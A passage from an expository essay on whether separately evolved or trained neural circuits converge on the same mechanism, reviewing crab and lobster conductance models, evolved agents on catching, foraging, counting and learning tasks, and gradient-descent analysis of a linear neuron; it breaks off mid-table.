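Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, measured three potassium conductances in one identified neuron, the inferior cardiac neuron, in 22 crab preparations. A conductance here is how easily one kind of ion crosses the cell's membrane. For the three conductances, the highest value was 3.1, 4.0 and 2.9 times the lowest. Yet each type of neuron in the same ganglion has a characteristic, stereotyped firing pattern.

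Modellers often average such variation away, but the averaged circuit may not behave like the originals. In the two-neuron rhythm, for example, swapping the numbers of A and B doesn't change what the circuit does. But if we average the original's parameters with those of the renumbered copy, both biases become −3 and the weights between the neurons cancel to zero. The averaged circuit is two unconnected neurons that each store one bit, and it has no rhythm.

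Researchers know which neuron is which in crabs, so renumbering cannot cause this problem, but averaging can still fail. Golowasch and colleagues showed this in a simulated neuron with five adjustable conductances. They created 2,000 versions with random values and found 164 that fired one spike at the peak of each slow wave of activity. A neuron with the average conductances of these 164 fired three spikes. They then drew another 500 sets of values within one standard deviation of the average, accounting for how the conductances varied together. Only 28% of these models fired a single spike.

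Averaging fails here because a second spike depends on two conductances. The neuron needs enough sodium conductance to start the spike and enough of one type of potassium conductance to reset the membrane first. A neuron that is low in either fires once. On a graph of the two conductances, the one-spike neurons fill an L-shaped region, and their average falls outside it, where both conductances are high enough for further spikes. Neither conductance alone splits the neurons into two classes, so looking at them separately would not reveal this. Averaging did work for neurons that fired several spikes. Golowasch and colleagues demonstrated the failure only in simulated neurons, since their crab measurements did not include the sodium conductance.

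Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) moved from single neurons to a whole circuit. They modelled the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons in the ganglion fire in turn. A pacemaker group fires first and inhibits the other two, which fire as they recover from the inhibition, the LP neuron before the PY neurons. The model had one neuron for each group and seven synapses, each with five or six strengths. They also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations, which took several months on a cluster of computers.

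Of these circuits, 4,047,375, or 20%, fired in the right order. For a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues used recordings from 99 lobsters to define normal ranges for 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst. Of the original set, 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%, fell within all 15 ranges. These included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses covered the full range of strengths tested, from zero to 100 nanosiemens. The seventh, from LP to PY, is weak in real animals and exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the accepted circuits.

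The accepted ranges were fairly wide, with cycles lasting anywhere from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. So Prinz and colleagues also selected a fast, a medium and a slow circuit, and for each one collected all the circuits within 10% of it on all 15 features. These groups had 534, 633 and 207 members, and most synapses still varied over the full functional range within each group. The pacemaker varied less, because its burst period largely determined the speed of the circuit.

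Prinz and colleagues describe their result as similar activity from "widely disparate sets of underlying mechanisms", but what they varied was parameters. They accepted model neurons for the LP and PY roles only if the neurons fired on the rebound after inhibition, and LP models had to fire sooner than PY models. The accepted circuits may therefore mostly share one mechanism, in which the pacemaker silences both LP and PY, and LP recovers first. If so, the lobster models, like the walkers, differ widely in their parameters but have much in common when described more abstractly.

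Even if many parameter sets work, animals may not use them. The simulation covered every combination on a grid and did not take into account how a lobster's circuit develops. On these grounds, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned in *Models wagging the dog* whether a database of simulated circuits can adequately settle how real circuits are built. Two of these critics, Szucs and Selverston, had argued elsewhere that the consistent dynamics of such a small network suggest its parameters are tightly regulated.

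Prinz and colleagues noted that the range might also narrow because chemicals such as dopamine change the rhythm in a living animal, and a circuit that works in one chemical state may fail in another. Later simulations tested this with dopamine and with a drug that blocks potassium channels. The circuits that kept performing correctly still differed widely in some of their parameters.

Experiments on living neurons provide more direct evidence. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, found that adjusting synapses and membrane conductances can restore a target pattern of activity when the neurons themselves differ. Compensation may be easier through some components than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* modifies the pyloric model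 of Prinz and colleagues and starts from 100 circuits with different parameters and similar output. These circuits tolerated changes in their synapses better than changes in the neurons' own conductances.

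## How alike are agents evolved to recognise and track objects?

Beer and his colleagues could draw general principles from walking circuits because they analysed thirty of them. Beer analysed one agent in depth for the circle and diamond task, and wrote in 2003 that a comparison with other agents evolved on the task "remains to be performed". Researchers have since run well over a thousand evolutionary searches on related tasks. They have mostly compared the agents by behaviour or by a single summary number, and have analysed at most one network per study in full.

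### One agent that catches circles

The agent's eye has seven rays spread over 30 degrees, and each ray measures how near an object is. The circle is 30 units wide and fits exactly inside the diamond, so the two shapes differ only at the diamond's corners. The agent can see three of these corners, one on each side and one pointing down at the agent.

Beer chose the best agent from his fourteen runs. It averaged 99.83% on the 24 trials that evolution used for selection and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones. Part of the drop came from two bands of starting positions where the agent often missed circles. Both bands lie between positions that the selection trials covered.

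The agent first moves under the falling object, then sweeps back and forth beneath it. Under a circle, the sweeps shrink until the agent is centred. Under a diamond, the agent pauses at its second turn and then moves away. Beer tested shapes with every combination of the three visible corners. Either side corner was enough to make the agent avoid the object, while the bottom corner made little difference. So the agent was judging mainly by width, catching objects up to about 33 units wide and avoiding most wider ones.

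However, it also caught many objects about 40 units wide, and Beer traced this mistake to the timing of the sweeps. When an object covers the five central rays or all seven, inhibition outweighs excitation in the interneurons and the agent tends to stop moving. A circle enters the zone where this happens as the agent passes beneath it for the fourth time, so the agent stops and catches it. A wider object covers the same rays while it is still higher up, but it also enlarges the surrounding region in which the agent moves away, and the agent leaves a diamond after two passes. At a width of about 40, the third pass happens to fall in the stopping zone, so the agent stops. Beer predicted that still wider diamonds would produce two more ranges of mistaken catches, at the second pass and at the first, and he found them at widths of about 48 to 55 and from about 59 upwards.

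An agent with a simple width detector would avoid everything above a certain size. The mistaken catches result from the way this agent sweeps, so they could be used to test whether two agents share a mechanism. Another agent that also relied on width but swept at a different pace should make its mistakes at other widths. Beer's article applies this test only to the best agent and describes the others by their scores. The fourteen runs also differed slightly in protocol, so any differences between the agents could not be attributed to the random seed alone.

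Fitzpatrick's agents also relied on width, but this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because the task's geometry leaves an agent little else to use.

### Separate activity for circles and lines

Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo (2017), in *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters*, had many more runs to compare. Their agents had to catch circles and avoid horizontal lines of the same width. They had the same body and eye as Beer's agents, but their interneurons were spiking neurons, which build up a voltage, fire a brief pulse when it reaches a threshold and then reset. Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo also did not require the left half of the network to mirror the right, as Beer had.

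Evolution was run 100 times for each network size from one to six interneurons. No network with one spiking interneuron solved the task. Networks with two could solve it and evolved as reliably as larger ones, whereas on the selective-attention task small networks evolved less reliably than larger ones.

The best agent with three interneurons scored 97.8%. Two of the interneurons were inhibitory and fired while the agent scanned an object. The third was excitatory. It was silent when a line fell but fired near the end of circle trials, when the agent had to centre itself precisely.

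To find out whether other agents also used their neurons differently for the two shapes, Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo calculated transfer entropy, a measure of influence between neurons, separately for each trial. With three interneurons, each trial gives a table of nine numbers, one for each ordered pair of neurons and one for each neuron's influence on itself. This table is called an effective network. Each agent had 48 of them, from 24 circle trials and 24 line trials.

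They then grouped the 48 effective networks by similarity. A clustering program joins the most similar ones first and continues until all are in a single tree. Cutting the tree produces groups, and the researchers looked for the smallest number of groups in which no group mixed circle trials with line trials. From this they defined the cluster specialisation coefficient:

CSC = 1 − (smallest number of unmixed groups) / 48

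If the tree splits into one group of circle trials and one of line trials, the coefficient is 1 − 2/48, or about 0.96, which the paper gives as 0.95. If separating the shapes takes 12 groups, the coefficient is 0.75. If every trial has to be its own group, it is 0.

Every agent with the top coefficient performed well, whatever its network size. Most agents with a fitness of 90% or more had a high coefficient, but some had a coefficient of 0. Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo concluded that task-specific effective networks are sufficient for high performance but not necessary.

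The agents with a coefficient of 0 show that a high coefficient is not necessary, but it is less clear how different these agents really are. If the tree is cut at a single height, the coefficient falls to 0 whenever the most similar pair of trials is one circle trial and one line trial, even if the other 46 trials separate well.

The claim of sufficiency is weaker. The coefficient measures only whether activity differs between circles and lines, so an agent that reliably caught lines and avoided circles could have the top coefficient and a fitness near zero. Evolution would discard such an agent, so it would not appear among the winners of the runs. Those winners also mostly performed well, which left few poor agents that could have been counterexamples.

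The coefficient may also be a result of success rather than a cause of it. A successful agent keeps a circle in view until the end of the trial as it catches it, but loses sight of a line as it avoids it, so its sensors receive quite different input in the two kinds of trial. This alone could make the activity differ. Transfer entropy was averaged over the whole trial, including the part after the agent had moved away. Measuring it only up to the point where the agent's movements diverge would help distinguish the two explanations.

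Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo claim only a correlation, and they propose rewarding a high coefficient during evolution to see whether this produces better agents. But they also extend the result to all categorisation tasks, arguing that the network and the search are generic. They tested only one task, with one body and two categories that require opposite movements. If an agent had to catch both circles and lines, it would not need to distinguish them.

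The coefficient compares trials within one agent, which is its main limitation for comparing runs. Two agents can both score 0.95 even if their patterns for circles have nothing in common. Agents with the top coefficient varied widely in their mix of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, but each had one pattern for circles and another for lines.

### Different blind spots

Agents from separate runs can also be compared by where they fail. Goldenberg and colleagues did this with agents that had to catch two falling objects in turn. They generated 100,000 random trials, sorted them into types and tested agents on each type. About 31% of the trials were easy, because the nearer object landed first and the second was still in view after the first catch. In 39%, the second object was out of sight after the first catch, so the agent had to remember something about it. In the rarest type, which their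 best agent usually got wrong, one object overtook the other out of the agent's view.

| Agent | Interneurons | Caught both objects, all trials | Caught both, unseen overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall | 10 | 99% | 20% |
| Best with two interneurons | 2 | 97% | 68% |
| Best at unseen overtaking | 4 | 92% | 89% |

The best agent apparently follows the closer object when it can no longer keep both in view. This works in nearly every trial, but when the farther object is faster, the agent goes after the wrong one first. The agent with four interneurons handles these trials well, but it catches both objects only 76% of the time when the first starts directly overhead and both fall diagonally in the same direction without crossing.

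Another agent with four interneurons used a much cruder method, following the closer object and then continuing in the same direction. It caught both objects in 97% of the trials where this method works and in 46% of those where it had to turn back. Four of the other 15 agents with four interneurons showed a milder form of the same pattern. Separate runs can therefore produce the same shortcut as well as different weaknesses.

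Goldenberg and colleagues estimated that an agent's line of descent would encounter fewer than 0.27 unseen-overtaking trials on average over a whole run, so at least three runs in four would include none. When they added one of these trials early in the run, the average score on this trial type rose. The size of the effect is uncertain because they repeated the search only four times per network size under the new schedule, compared with sixteen under the old one. Still, the result suggests that some differences between runs come from the trials each run happened to include.

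Goldenberg and colleagues compared only the agents' behaviour, leaving how these strengths and weaknesses relate to the networks' dynamics to future work. Agents with different weaknesses must differ somewhere inside, but agents that share a weakness may still work differently.

### A switch that evolved repeatedly

The best case for convergence comes from agents that look for food. Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin evolved them on a 30-by-30 grid in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents* (1999; published in *Neural Computation* in 2001). Poison was scattered over the whole grid, while food appeared only in one corner zone. Each agent had 150 steps to eat as much food and as little poison as it could. It sensed its own cell and the three cells ahead, but could tell food from poison only when standing on it. Its network had 15 to 50 neurons, each either on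 or off.

The task had four versions, with or without a sensor for the agent's position on the grid, and with the border of the food zone marked or unmarked. In all four, the most successful agents switched between exploring and grazing. When exploring, they walked in straight lines and ignored anything to the side. When grazing, they turned to inspect nearby items and stayed in a small area.

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues then held individual neurons on or off. In the successful agents, holding one particular neuron on made the agent explore wherever it was, and holding it off made it graze. They called it a command neuron, after nerve cells in animals such as crayfish and sea slugs that can trigger a whole pattern of behaviour. In one agent without a position sensor, holding the neuron on raised the average time to return to the food zone from 24 steps to 94. Holding it off raised the time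 to first find the zone from 56 steps to 114.

The neuron has this effect because it connects to the output neurons that drive the motors. When it is on, it adds the same amount to each output neuron's input at every step, so the agent reacts to the same sensor signals differently than when the neuron is off. One network can therefore have two sets of reflexes and switch between them.

The command neuron had the same role in agents with and without a position sensor, but it got its information in different ways. With the sensor, it responded to the agent's location and was on outside the food zone and off inside. Without the sensor, it acted as a short-term memory of eating. A meal switched it off, and it came back on after about five steps on average, though the delay varied, partly because of what the agent's sensors picked up. The agent kept grazing as long as it kept finding food.

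Both kinds of neuron were on and off in roughly the same places, so they couldn't be distinguished by mapping their activity. The difference showed when Aharonov-Barki and colleagues moved the food zone to another wall. Agents with a position sensor kept grazing in the old corner and scored almost nothing. Agents with the memory neuron found the new zone and grazed there, and they could also handle two zones at once.

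The agents with these two mechanisms had different sensors, so comparing them does not show how much runs with identical settings vary. Among agents with the same sensors, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues report that the command neuron appeared consistently, although the rest of the network differed in structure and in some of its functions. The 1999 version does not give the number of runs, so it does not show how often a successful agent lacked a command neuron.

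Whether a command neuron evolved also depended on the layout of the task. When the food zone was in the middle of the grid instead of beside a wall, agents evolved to walk in diagonals. They still seemed to switch between searching and grazing, but no single neuron was responsible.

### Two agents that have to find each other

Most comparisons of separate runs measure how the evolved agents differ. Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo, in *The Dynamics of Social Interaction among Evolved Model Agents*, also had agents from different runs interact. Their task comes from experiments with people. Two agents move along a ring and have to find each other and stay together. Each can meet the other agent, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that copies the other agent's movements at a distance. Each agent has only one sensor, which responds the same way to all three when they are close by. During evolution,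 each agent's partner was always an exact copy of itself.

Merritt and colleagues did 100 runs each with two, three and four neurons. They retested the 300 resulting agents from 36,000 starting positions, and 26 passed a threshold of 99%. Of these, 18 met their partner, crossed it a few times and then stayed next to it. The other eight kept crossing back and forth indefinitely. Once an agent did well enough, the fitness score gave it extra points for crossing, yet most runs still ended with agents that stopped.

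The analysis showed how one of the agents that kept crossing told a partner from an object. The agent moves one way when its sensor is off and reverses when the sensor comes on. When it meets a fixed object, it turns back a few times and then drifts past. When it meets another agent, the partner reverses too, so each keeps triggering the other's sensor and the crossing never stops.

With the sensor held at an intermediate level, this agent's network also had a limit cycle. To see whether this explained the back-and-forth movement, Merritt and colleagues checked all 26 networks. Four of the eight that kept crossing had a limit cycle, as did four of the 18 that stopped, so neither strategy needs one. From the first network alone, it would have been easy to mistake the limit cycle for part of the mechanism.

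They then paired agents from different runs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, pairs of three-neuron agents averaged 0.78 and pairs of four-neuron agents 0.84. Despite these intermediate averages, most pairs either did well or failed, so agents that were near-perfect with their own copies could fail with each other.

It was hard to predict which pairs would perform well together. Pairs with more similar parameters did somewhat better, with a correlation between parameter distance and performance of −0.52 for agents with three neurons and −0.27 for those with four. But when the researchers grouped agents by similar parameters, pairs from the same group did no better. It also made no difference whether the two agents used the same crossing strategy or whether both had limit cycles. One pair scored 1 in one arrangement and 0.67 when the agents swapped sides of the ring.

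Pairing different agents reveals differences that a test with copies cannot, because a copy always responds in the way the agent evolved to handle. It does not show what those differences are, and two agents that fail to work together might still detect a partner by the same mechanism but at incompatible speeds. Merritt and colleagues found that the agent they had analysed would cross repeatedly with a decoy that moved back and forth at certain rates and distances. The agent had evolved sensitivity to some patterns of movement, and another agent might produce patterns outside that range.

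### Agents that count

Counting is a harder test because an agent has to keep track of something its sensors never show all at once. Izquierdo's *Evolution of Embodied Agents on a Numerical Cognition Task* adapts experiments with honeybees. An agent moves along a line past three, four or five identical landmarks, one of which has food. It then returns to the start and must stop at the same landmark with the food gone. The distances to the landmarks change between trials, so the agent can't rely on remembering how far it travelled.

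Izquierdo did 1,200 runs with networks of three to seven neurons, and 32 succeeded. Of these, 22 solved the version with three landmarks, seven solved the one with four and three solved the one with five. When he tested the 22 agents on a much wider range of landmark positions, all of them still worked far beyond the range they had evolved on. The least flexible agent covered an area of positions 5.9 times larger than the original, and the most flexible covered one 36.9 times larger. Some networks with three neurons did better than some with five.

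The agents also moved differently. Most went straight to the right landmark and stayed, while a few circled back and forth over it or overshot and returned. Izquierdo takes the spread in flexibility as a sign that the agents may use different strategies and neural implementations. He has not yet analysed the networks, and he plans to study a set of successful agents instead of the best one.

An agent could pass Izquierdo's test using at least two quite different mechanisms. It might move to a new internal state at each landmark, as a person does when counting. Or it might add up the total time its landmark sensor has been active, without any separate steps. Because every landmark had the same width, both kinds of agent would stop in the same place. Izquierdo notes that varying the width would distinguish them.

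## Do networks evolved to learn share a common structure?

Izquierdo has not yet checked whether his counting agents use discrete internal states, but Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007), in *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*, checked this for small networks that learn. Circuits from separate runs implemented different finite state machines, which are sets of discrete states with rules for moving between them on each input. But all of these machines reduced to the same simplest one. This looks like strong convergence, although the task forces much of it.

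### A task that requires learning

The task comes from experiments on the sea slug *Aplysia*, which can learn that a food is inedible. The agent meets two foods, X and Y. Only X is edible in environment A, and only Y is edible in environment B. The agent has a smell sensor that distinguishes the foods, a reward sensor and a mouth. It cannot sense which environment it is in, and the environment can change without warning between trials.

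Each trial starts with 10 time units of smell. During the next 10 units, with the smell gone, the program measures the error E of the mouth's position, from 0 for fully correct to 1 for fully wrong. After a delay of 8 to 10 units, the agent receives a reward of R = 1 − 2E for 10 units, and the next trial begins 16 to 24 units later. Keeping the mouth shut for inedible food brings as much reward as opening it for edible food, so a single trial is enough to identify the environment. An agent that opens its mouth to X and receives a negative reward must be in B. It should therefore open its mouth the next time it smells Y, even if it has never met Y in B.

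Agents without this kind of learning get only half of a random sequence right. They might always open their mouths, for example, or open them only for X, or repeat whichever action last brought a positive reward. Some of these strategies appeared in every initial population and could take over before learning evolved. Phattanasri and colleagues therefore tested agents on every possible order of foods, gave later trials more weight, and lengthened the sequences in stages from two trials to eight.

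The networks were CTRNNs with fixed connections, so they had to store whatever they learned in the activity of their neurons. Of 12 runs with six neurons, 8 reached high fitness. One or two neurons in the best of these circuits were often stuck fully on or off, which suggested that smaller circuits could work. Eight of 10 runs succeeded with three neurons, and 7 of 10 with four. Fitness rose in steps, and the circuit at each plateau handled some sequences of foods but not others. Every run had such plateaus, but their number and the sequences involved varied, so the runs reached the solution through different intermediate stages.

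### Where the best circuit stores the environment

The best three-neuron circuit scored 99.97% on 500 sets of all possible ten-trial sequences, each with one change of environment. It also handled sequences of up to 50 trials. After each change it made one mistake, which no agent could avoid, and then responded correctly. One of its neurons had nearly the same output as the mouth neuron in environment B and nearly the opposite output in A, as if the connection between the two had changed sign, but the connections were fixed, so the difference had to come from something else.

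Phattanasri and colleagues analysed the circuit using phase portraits. The inputs act much like switches, so five portraits describe the circuit, one each for no input, the smell of X, the smell of Y, positive reward and negative reward. The portraits for no input, the smell of X and positive reward have two attractors each, while the other two have one. Between trials there is no input, and the circuit's state lies in one of two basins. The right-hand basin corresponds to environment A and the left-hand one to B.

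Suppose the agent smells X three times in a row and the environment changes from A to B after the first trial. On the first trial, the state stays near the right-hand attractors, the mouth opens and the reward is positive. The second trial starts the same way, but opening the mouth is now a mistake. The negative reward pulls the state to the left, and it is in the left-hand basin when the signal ends. On the third trial, the state therefore starts from a different point and follows a different path in response to X. The mouth stays closed, and the reward is positive again.

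### From a circuit to a finite state machine

The attractors alone do not describe how this circuit works, because the input often changes before the circuit's state reaches one. The researchers therefore sampled the state at the end of every smell and every reward over many trials. The samples fell into distinct clusters, one for each combination of environment and last signal. If each cluster is treated as one state, the circuit can be described as a finite state machine with eight states.

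| State | Last signal | Mouth | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Positive reward | Not scored | Smell of X leads to A3, smell of Y to A2 |
| A2 | Smell of Y | Closed | Positive reward leads to A1, negative to B4 |
| A3 | Smell of X | Open | Positive reward leads to A1, negative to B4 |
| A4 | Negative reward | Not scored | Smell of X leads to A3, smell of Y to A2 |
| B1 | Positive reward | Not scored | Smell of X leads to B3, smell of Y to B2 |
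| B2 | Smell of Y | Open | Positive reward leads to B1, negative to A4 |
| B3 | Smell of X | Closed | Positive reward leads to B1, negative to A4 |
| B4 | Negative reward | Not scored | Smell of X leads to B3, smell of Y to B2 |

This machine has more states than it needs. Two states count as the same if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* calls this definition the foundation of automata theory. A1 and A4 are the same in this sense. From either one, the smell of X leads to A3 and the smell of Y leads to A2, so you can't tell from later responses which of the two the circuit was in. The same is true of B1 and B4. Merging each pair leaves six states.

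No more states can be merged if those that follow a smell count separately from those that follow a reward. For example, A2 and B3 both have the mouth closed, but after a positive reward, A2 leads to A1 and B3 leads to B1, and the next smell of X then opens the mouth in only one case. A3 and B2, which both have the mouth open, differ in the same way.

The extra states A4 and B4 apparently arise because the circuit's dynamics take one more trial to settle after the environment changes. All the successful circuits with fixed connections implemented finite state machines of this general kind. The machines differed from run to run, but Phattanasri and colleagues found that each could be reduced to the minimal machine for the task.

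### How much does the agreement prove?

Any circuit that answers every sequence correctly must be in different states after a series of trials in environment A and after a series in environment B, whatever its wiring. Suppose two identical copies of a circuit went through one series each and ended up in the same state. If the next smell is X, the copy from A should open its mouth and the copy from B should not. But the copies have the same connections, state and input, so they respond in the same way, and one of them is wrong.

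By the same reasoning, a circuit must distinguish any two states that are separate in the minimal machine. It need not distinguish A1 from A4, because the task never requires different responses after them. Reducing a machine removes exactly the distinctions that the task does not require. A circuit whose machine did not reduce to the minimal one would have answered some sequence of foods wrongly.

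This argument does not explain why the states formed a few separate clusters. In principle, a circuit could end every trial at a slightly different point, depending on its whole history, and still respond correctly. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the states of the minimal machine, which makes such a circuit less likely. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* adds the condition that the computation be robust. Each state of the machine then corresponds to a separate region of the network's state space. Each region has some room inside it, so a small disturbance need not push the network out.

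Casey's theorem concerns networks that update in steps. The food circuits change continuously, but sampling them once per signal makes them close to a stepwise system, with the random delays acting as disturbances. Maass and Orponen showed in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* that even arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce stepwise analogue models of computation to the power of finite automata, machines with a finite number of states that accept or reject sequences.

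The agreement between runs is therefore mostly evidence that the runs succeeded at a task with few distinct situations and some variation in timing. It is weak evidence of how the circuits distinguish those situations. A self-exciting neuron, an inhibitory pair or, if the gaps are short enough, a slow neuron could each store which environment the agent is in, and all could yield the same minimal machine. To learn whether evolution favours one of these, an analyst would have to compare the circuits' phase portraits, but Phattanasri and colleagues published those only for the best three-neuron circuit.

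### What the machine leaves out

Kolen had warned earlier that an extracted machine may partly reflect the choices of whoever extracts it. He used the example of a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. If an observer checks the dot at regular intervals and records only whether it is on the left or right, wheels of different speeds produce sequences that follow one kind of grammar. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the same motion produces sequences that require a more complex kind of grammar.

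A second problem arises when nearby states move apart over time. Kolen ran a three-neuron network from a thousand starting points within a ball of radius 0.01, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole region the network visits. In such a network, a cluster of similar states has no single next state, however small the cluster.

The food circuits seem to avoid this second problem, because the best one still responded correctly after 50 trials. Reducing the machine also solves part of the first problem. Each cluster contained smaller groups, so the researchers could have extracted a larger machine. For instance, the circuit reaches the left-hand group in A4 from B2 and the right-hand group from B3. It responds to the next smell in the same way from either group, so the larger machine would reduce to the same six states. Sampling at the end of each signal is still the analyst's choice.

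Phattanasri and colleagues stressed that the machines only summarise how the circuits normally operate and are not equivalent to their dynamics. A cluster need not contain an attractor, so a circuit may hold some states only for a limited time. The machine also can't be used to predict how the circuit will respond to disturbances larger than those it normally receives.

The phase portrait for negative reward shows only one attractor, so a reward signal that lasted long enough would bring the circuit to the same place from almost any starting state. The circuit could then no longer switch from A to B in one case and from B to A in the other. The switch works because the reward ends after 10 time units, before the paths from different starting states converge. The finite state machine doesn't represent durations, so it implies that the switch works for a signal of any length. The circuit tolerated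 much longer and shorter delays between signals well, but the researchers did not report tests with longer signals. A circuit from another run could have two attractors under negative reward and switch correctly even after a long signal, yet reduce to the same finite state machine.

### Learning without discrete states

If the finite state machine comes from the task, a task without discrete alternatives should not produce one. Izquierdo, Harvey and Beer (2008), in *Associative learning on a continuum in evolved dynamical networks*, evolved CTRNNs with fixed connections to associate a temperature with food. In one version, the temperature came from a small set of values, and the most successful circuits had internal dynamics like those of a finite state machine. In the other, the temperature could be any value within a range. The researchers could not extract a finite state machine from these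 circuits, and instead extracted what they call a continuous state machine.

The argument about histories partly predicts this. Any two different temperatures call for different behaviour later, so a perfect circuit would need a different state for each of infinitely many temperatures. But evolved circuits do not have to be perfect. If the temperature lies between 0 and 10 degrees and an error of one degree is acceptable, a circuit could round every temperature to 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and store one of five values. The most successful circuits apparently did not use this shortcut, although in principle it would have been enough to succeed.

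### One attractor can be enough

A network does not need two attractors to produce the two modes of behaviour an agent needs. Buckley, Fine and colleagues (2008), in *Monostable controllers for adaptive behaviour*, evolved agents that steer towards a light with a single light sensor. The program occasionally moves the sensor between the front and back of the body without any signal. The agent cannot reverse, so it has to steer differently for each position. In 70 runs with networks that had no recurrent connections or other internal memory, no agent learned to handle both positions.

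Only three of 50 runs with ordinary four-neuron CTRNNs succeeded. All three networks had two attractors, and when the researchers removed the light during a trial, the state settled at one attractor if the sensor was at the front and at the other if it was at the back. This is much like the food circuit's memory.

Buckley and colleagues then did 50 runs in which they steered evolution towards networks with a single attractor. They set all biases to zero, which makes the zero state a resting point, and rejected any network in which a small disturbance from that point would grow. For a single neuron, this means a self-weight below 1. The limit is 1 rather than 4 because their output function, tanh, has a maximum slope of 1 rather than 1/4. Two of the runs succeeded, and each of the resulting networks settled at a single point from all 50 random starting states.

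These agents also had two modes of behaviour, and the network's state moved through a different region in each. Both regions lay in the same basin of attraction, so without input the difference between them would fade. The agent's own movement maintained the difference. As it steered, its light sensor produced a pattern of signals that kept the network in its current mode, until the sensor changed position and the pattern broke down.

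In the food task, the agent has no such help because it receives no input between trials. A circuit with one attractor would have to rely on slow decay, and its memory of the environment would be lost if the gap were long enough. Buckley and colleagues suggest that some tasks may be "attractor hungry", meaning that agents can hardly solve them without several attractors.

Single-basin solutions became common in networks with ten neurons, even when nothing favoured them. The counts in this table come from the percentages that Buckley and colleagues reported for 50 runs of each kind.

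| Ten-neuron networks | Successful runs | Used only one basin | Had only one attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| Biases set to zero | 22 | 12 | 1 |
| Biases set to zero, unstable networks rejected | 30 | 27 | 24 |

The top row is the most relevant to separate runs with the same settings. Of the 14 successful networks, seven moved between basins during their lives and seven stayed in one, though four of the latter had other attractors that they never used. We therefore can't reliably infer how an agent stores its mode from the number of attractors in its network, and an analysis of only one of these 14 networks could easily have misrepresented the rest.

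### When connections can change

Learning in animals involves synaptic plasticity, the ability of connections between neurons to change. Phattanasri and colleagues also evolved networks with this ability. A connection between two neurons grew stronger when their outputs differed by less than 0.5 and weaker when they differed by more. Evolution set a learning rate for each connection, so a six-neuron network had 90 parameters instead of 60.

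These networks were much harder to evolve. All runs with four and five neurons failed, and only 2 of 15 runs with six neurons succeeded. Evolution could have set all the learning rates to zero and produced the same kind of solution as in the networks with fixed connections, but this never happened. The better of the two successful circuits scored 95.4% on the ten-trial test, slightly below the best fixed circuit.

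The circuit's plastic connections changed as fast as its neurons did, so they did not serve as a slow record of experience. The learning rates averaged 0.23, and none was below 0.06. At the average rate, a connection between two fully active neurons covers almost two-thirds of the distance to its maximum strength in about 4.5 time units, while a trial and the gap after it last 54 to 64. The researchers concluded that the connections acted more like additional neurons than like a separate learning mechanism. In effect, the circuit's state consisted of up to 36 numbers, six for the neurons and 30 for the connections between them.

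Phattanasri and colleagues tried to force a more conventional use of plasticity by limiting learning rates to 0.03. No run succeeded completely with this limit. The best agent could adapt to a change of environment in one direction but not back again. They thought they had run too few experiments to say whether plasticity is a disadvantage on this task.

Conversely, Izquierdo-Torres and Harvey, in *Hebbian Learning using Fixed Weight Evolved Dynamical 'Neural' Networks*, evolved small networks with fixed connections that behave as if their connections were plastic. Fast activity changes the state of slower parts of the network, and that state then shapes the fast activity, as a changing connection would. Knowing whether a network has plastic connections is therefore not enough to tell where it stores its memory.

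Later studies of plastic networks describe the connections themselves in terms of attractors. In *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks* (2020), evolution set only the rules by which connections change, and the connections quickly converged from random starting values to an attractor. *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano, 2026) presents networks for simulated walking whose connections either settle at fixed values or keep cycling along with the neurons' activity. Comparing only the neurons of two such networks would miss part of the mechanism.

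## What decides how far separate runs diverge?

Buckley and colleagues made networks with a single attractor far more common by restricting biases and stability, without changing the task or the body. The experimenter therefore partly controls how much separate runs differ, and several groups have measured this in recurrent networks trained by gradient descent. A network of one neuron is enough to show most of the reasons runs diverge, and knowing these reasons makes the groups' results easier to follow.

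### Many settings score equally

Qian and Pehlevan's networks have to reproduce a number after a delay, and their score depends only on the output at that one moment. The first networks had linear neurons, whose output equals their state, so the task reduces to one equation. A network of 100 such neurons has 10,000 recurrent weights, 100 input weights and 100 output weights, so the equation leaves 10,199 dimensions of freedom. Of these, 10,000 only rewrite the network in other coordinates and leave its output unchanged at every moment. The other 199 change its output only at moments that don't count towards the score.

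With a single linear neuron, we can write the equation out. Its state follows dy/dt = −y + wy, where w is the self-weight. A pulse that carries the number z sets the state to bz, and the output is cy, so b is the input weight and c the output weight. After a delay of 2, the output equals z if

b · c · e^(2(w − 1)) = 1.

With w = 1 and b = c = 1, the neuron holds the number unchanged. With w = 0, the state decays to 14% of its starting value, but setting b · c = 7.39 makes the answer exact, so both neurons have a perfect score.

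### The start limits the finish

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Let s be the rate, at a given moment, at which the error falls as the output rises, and let E be e^(2(w − 1)). With very small steps, b changes at the rate scE, c at the rate sbE and w at the rate 2sbcE. The rate of b² is 2b times the rate of b, or 2sbcE, which is also the rate of w. The same is true of c². So b² − w and c² − w stay constant during training, and the starting weights determine which of the many perfect solutions the neuron reaches.

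| | Small starting weights | Large starting weights |
|---|---|---|
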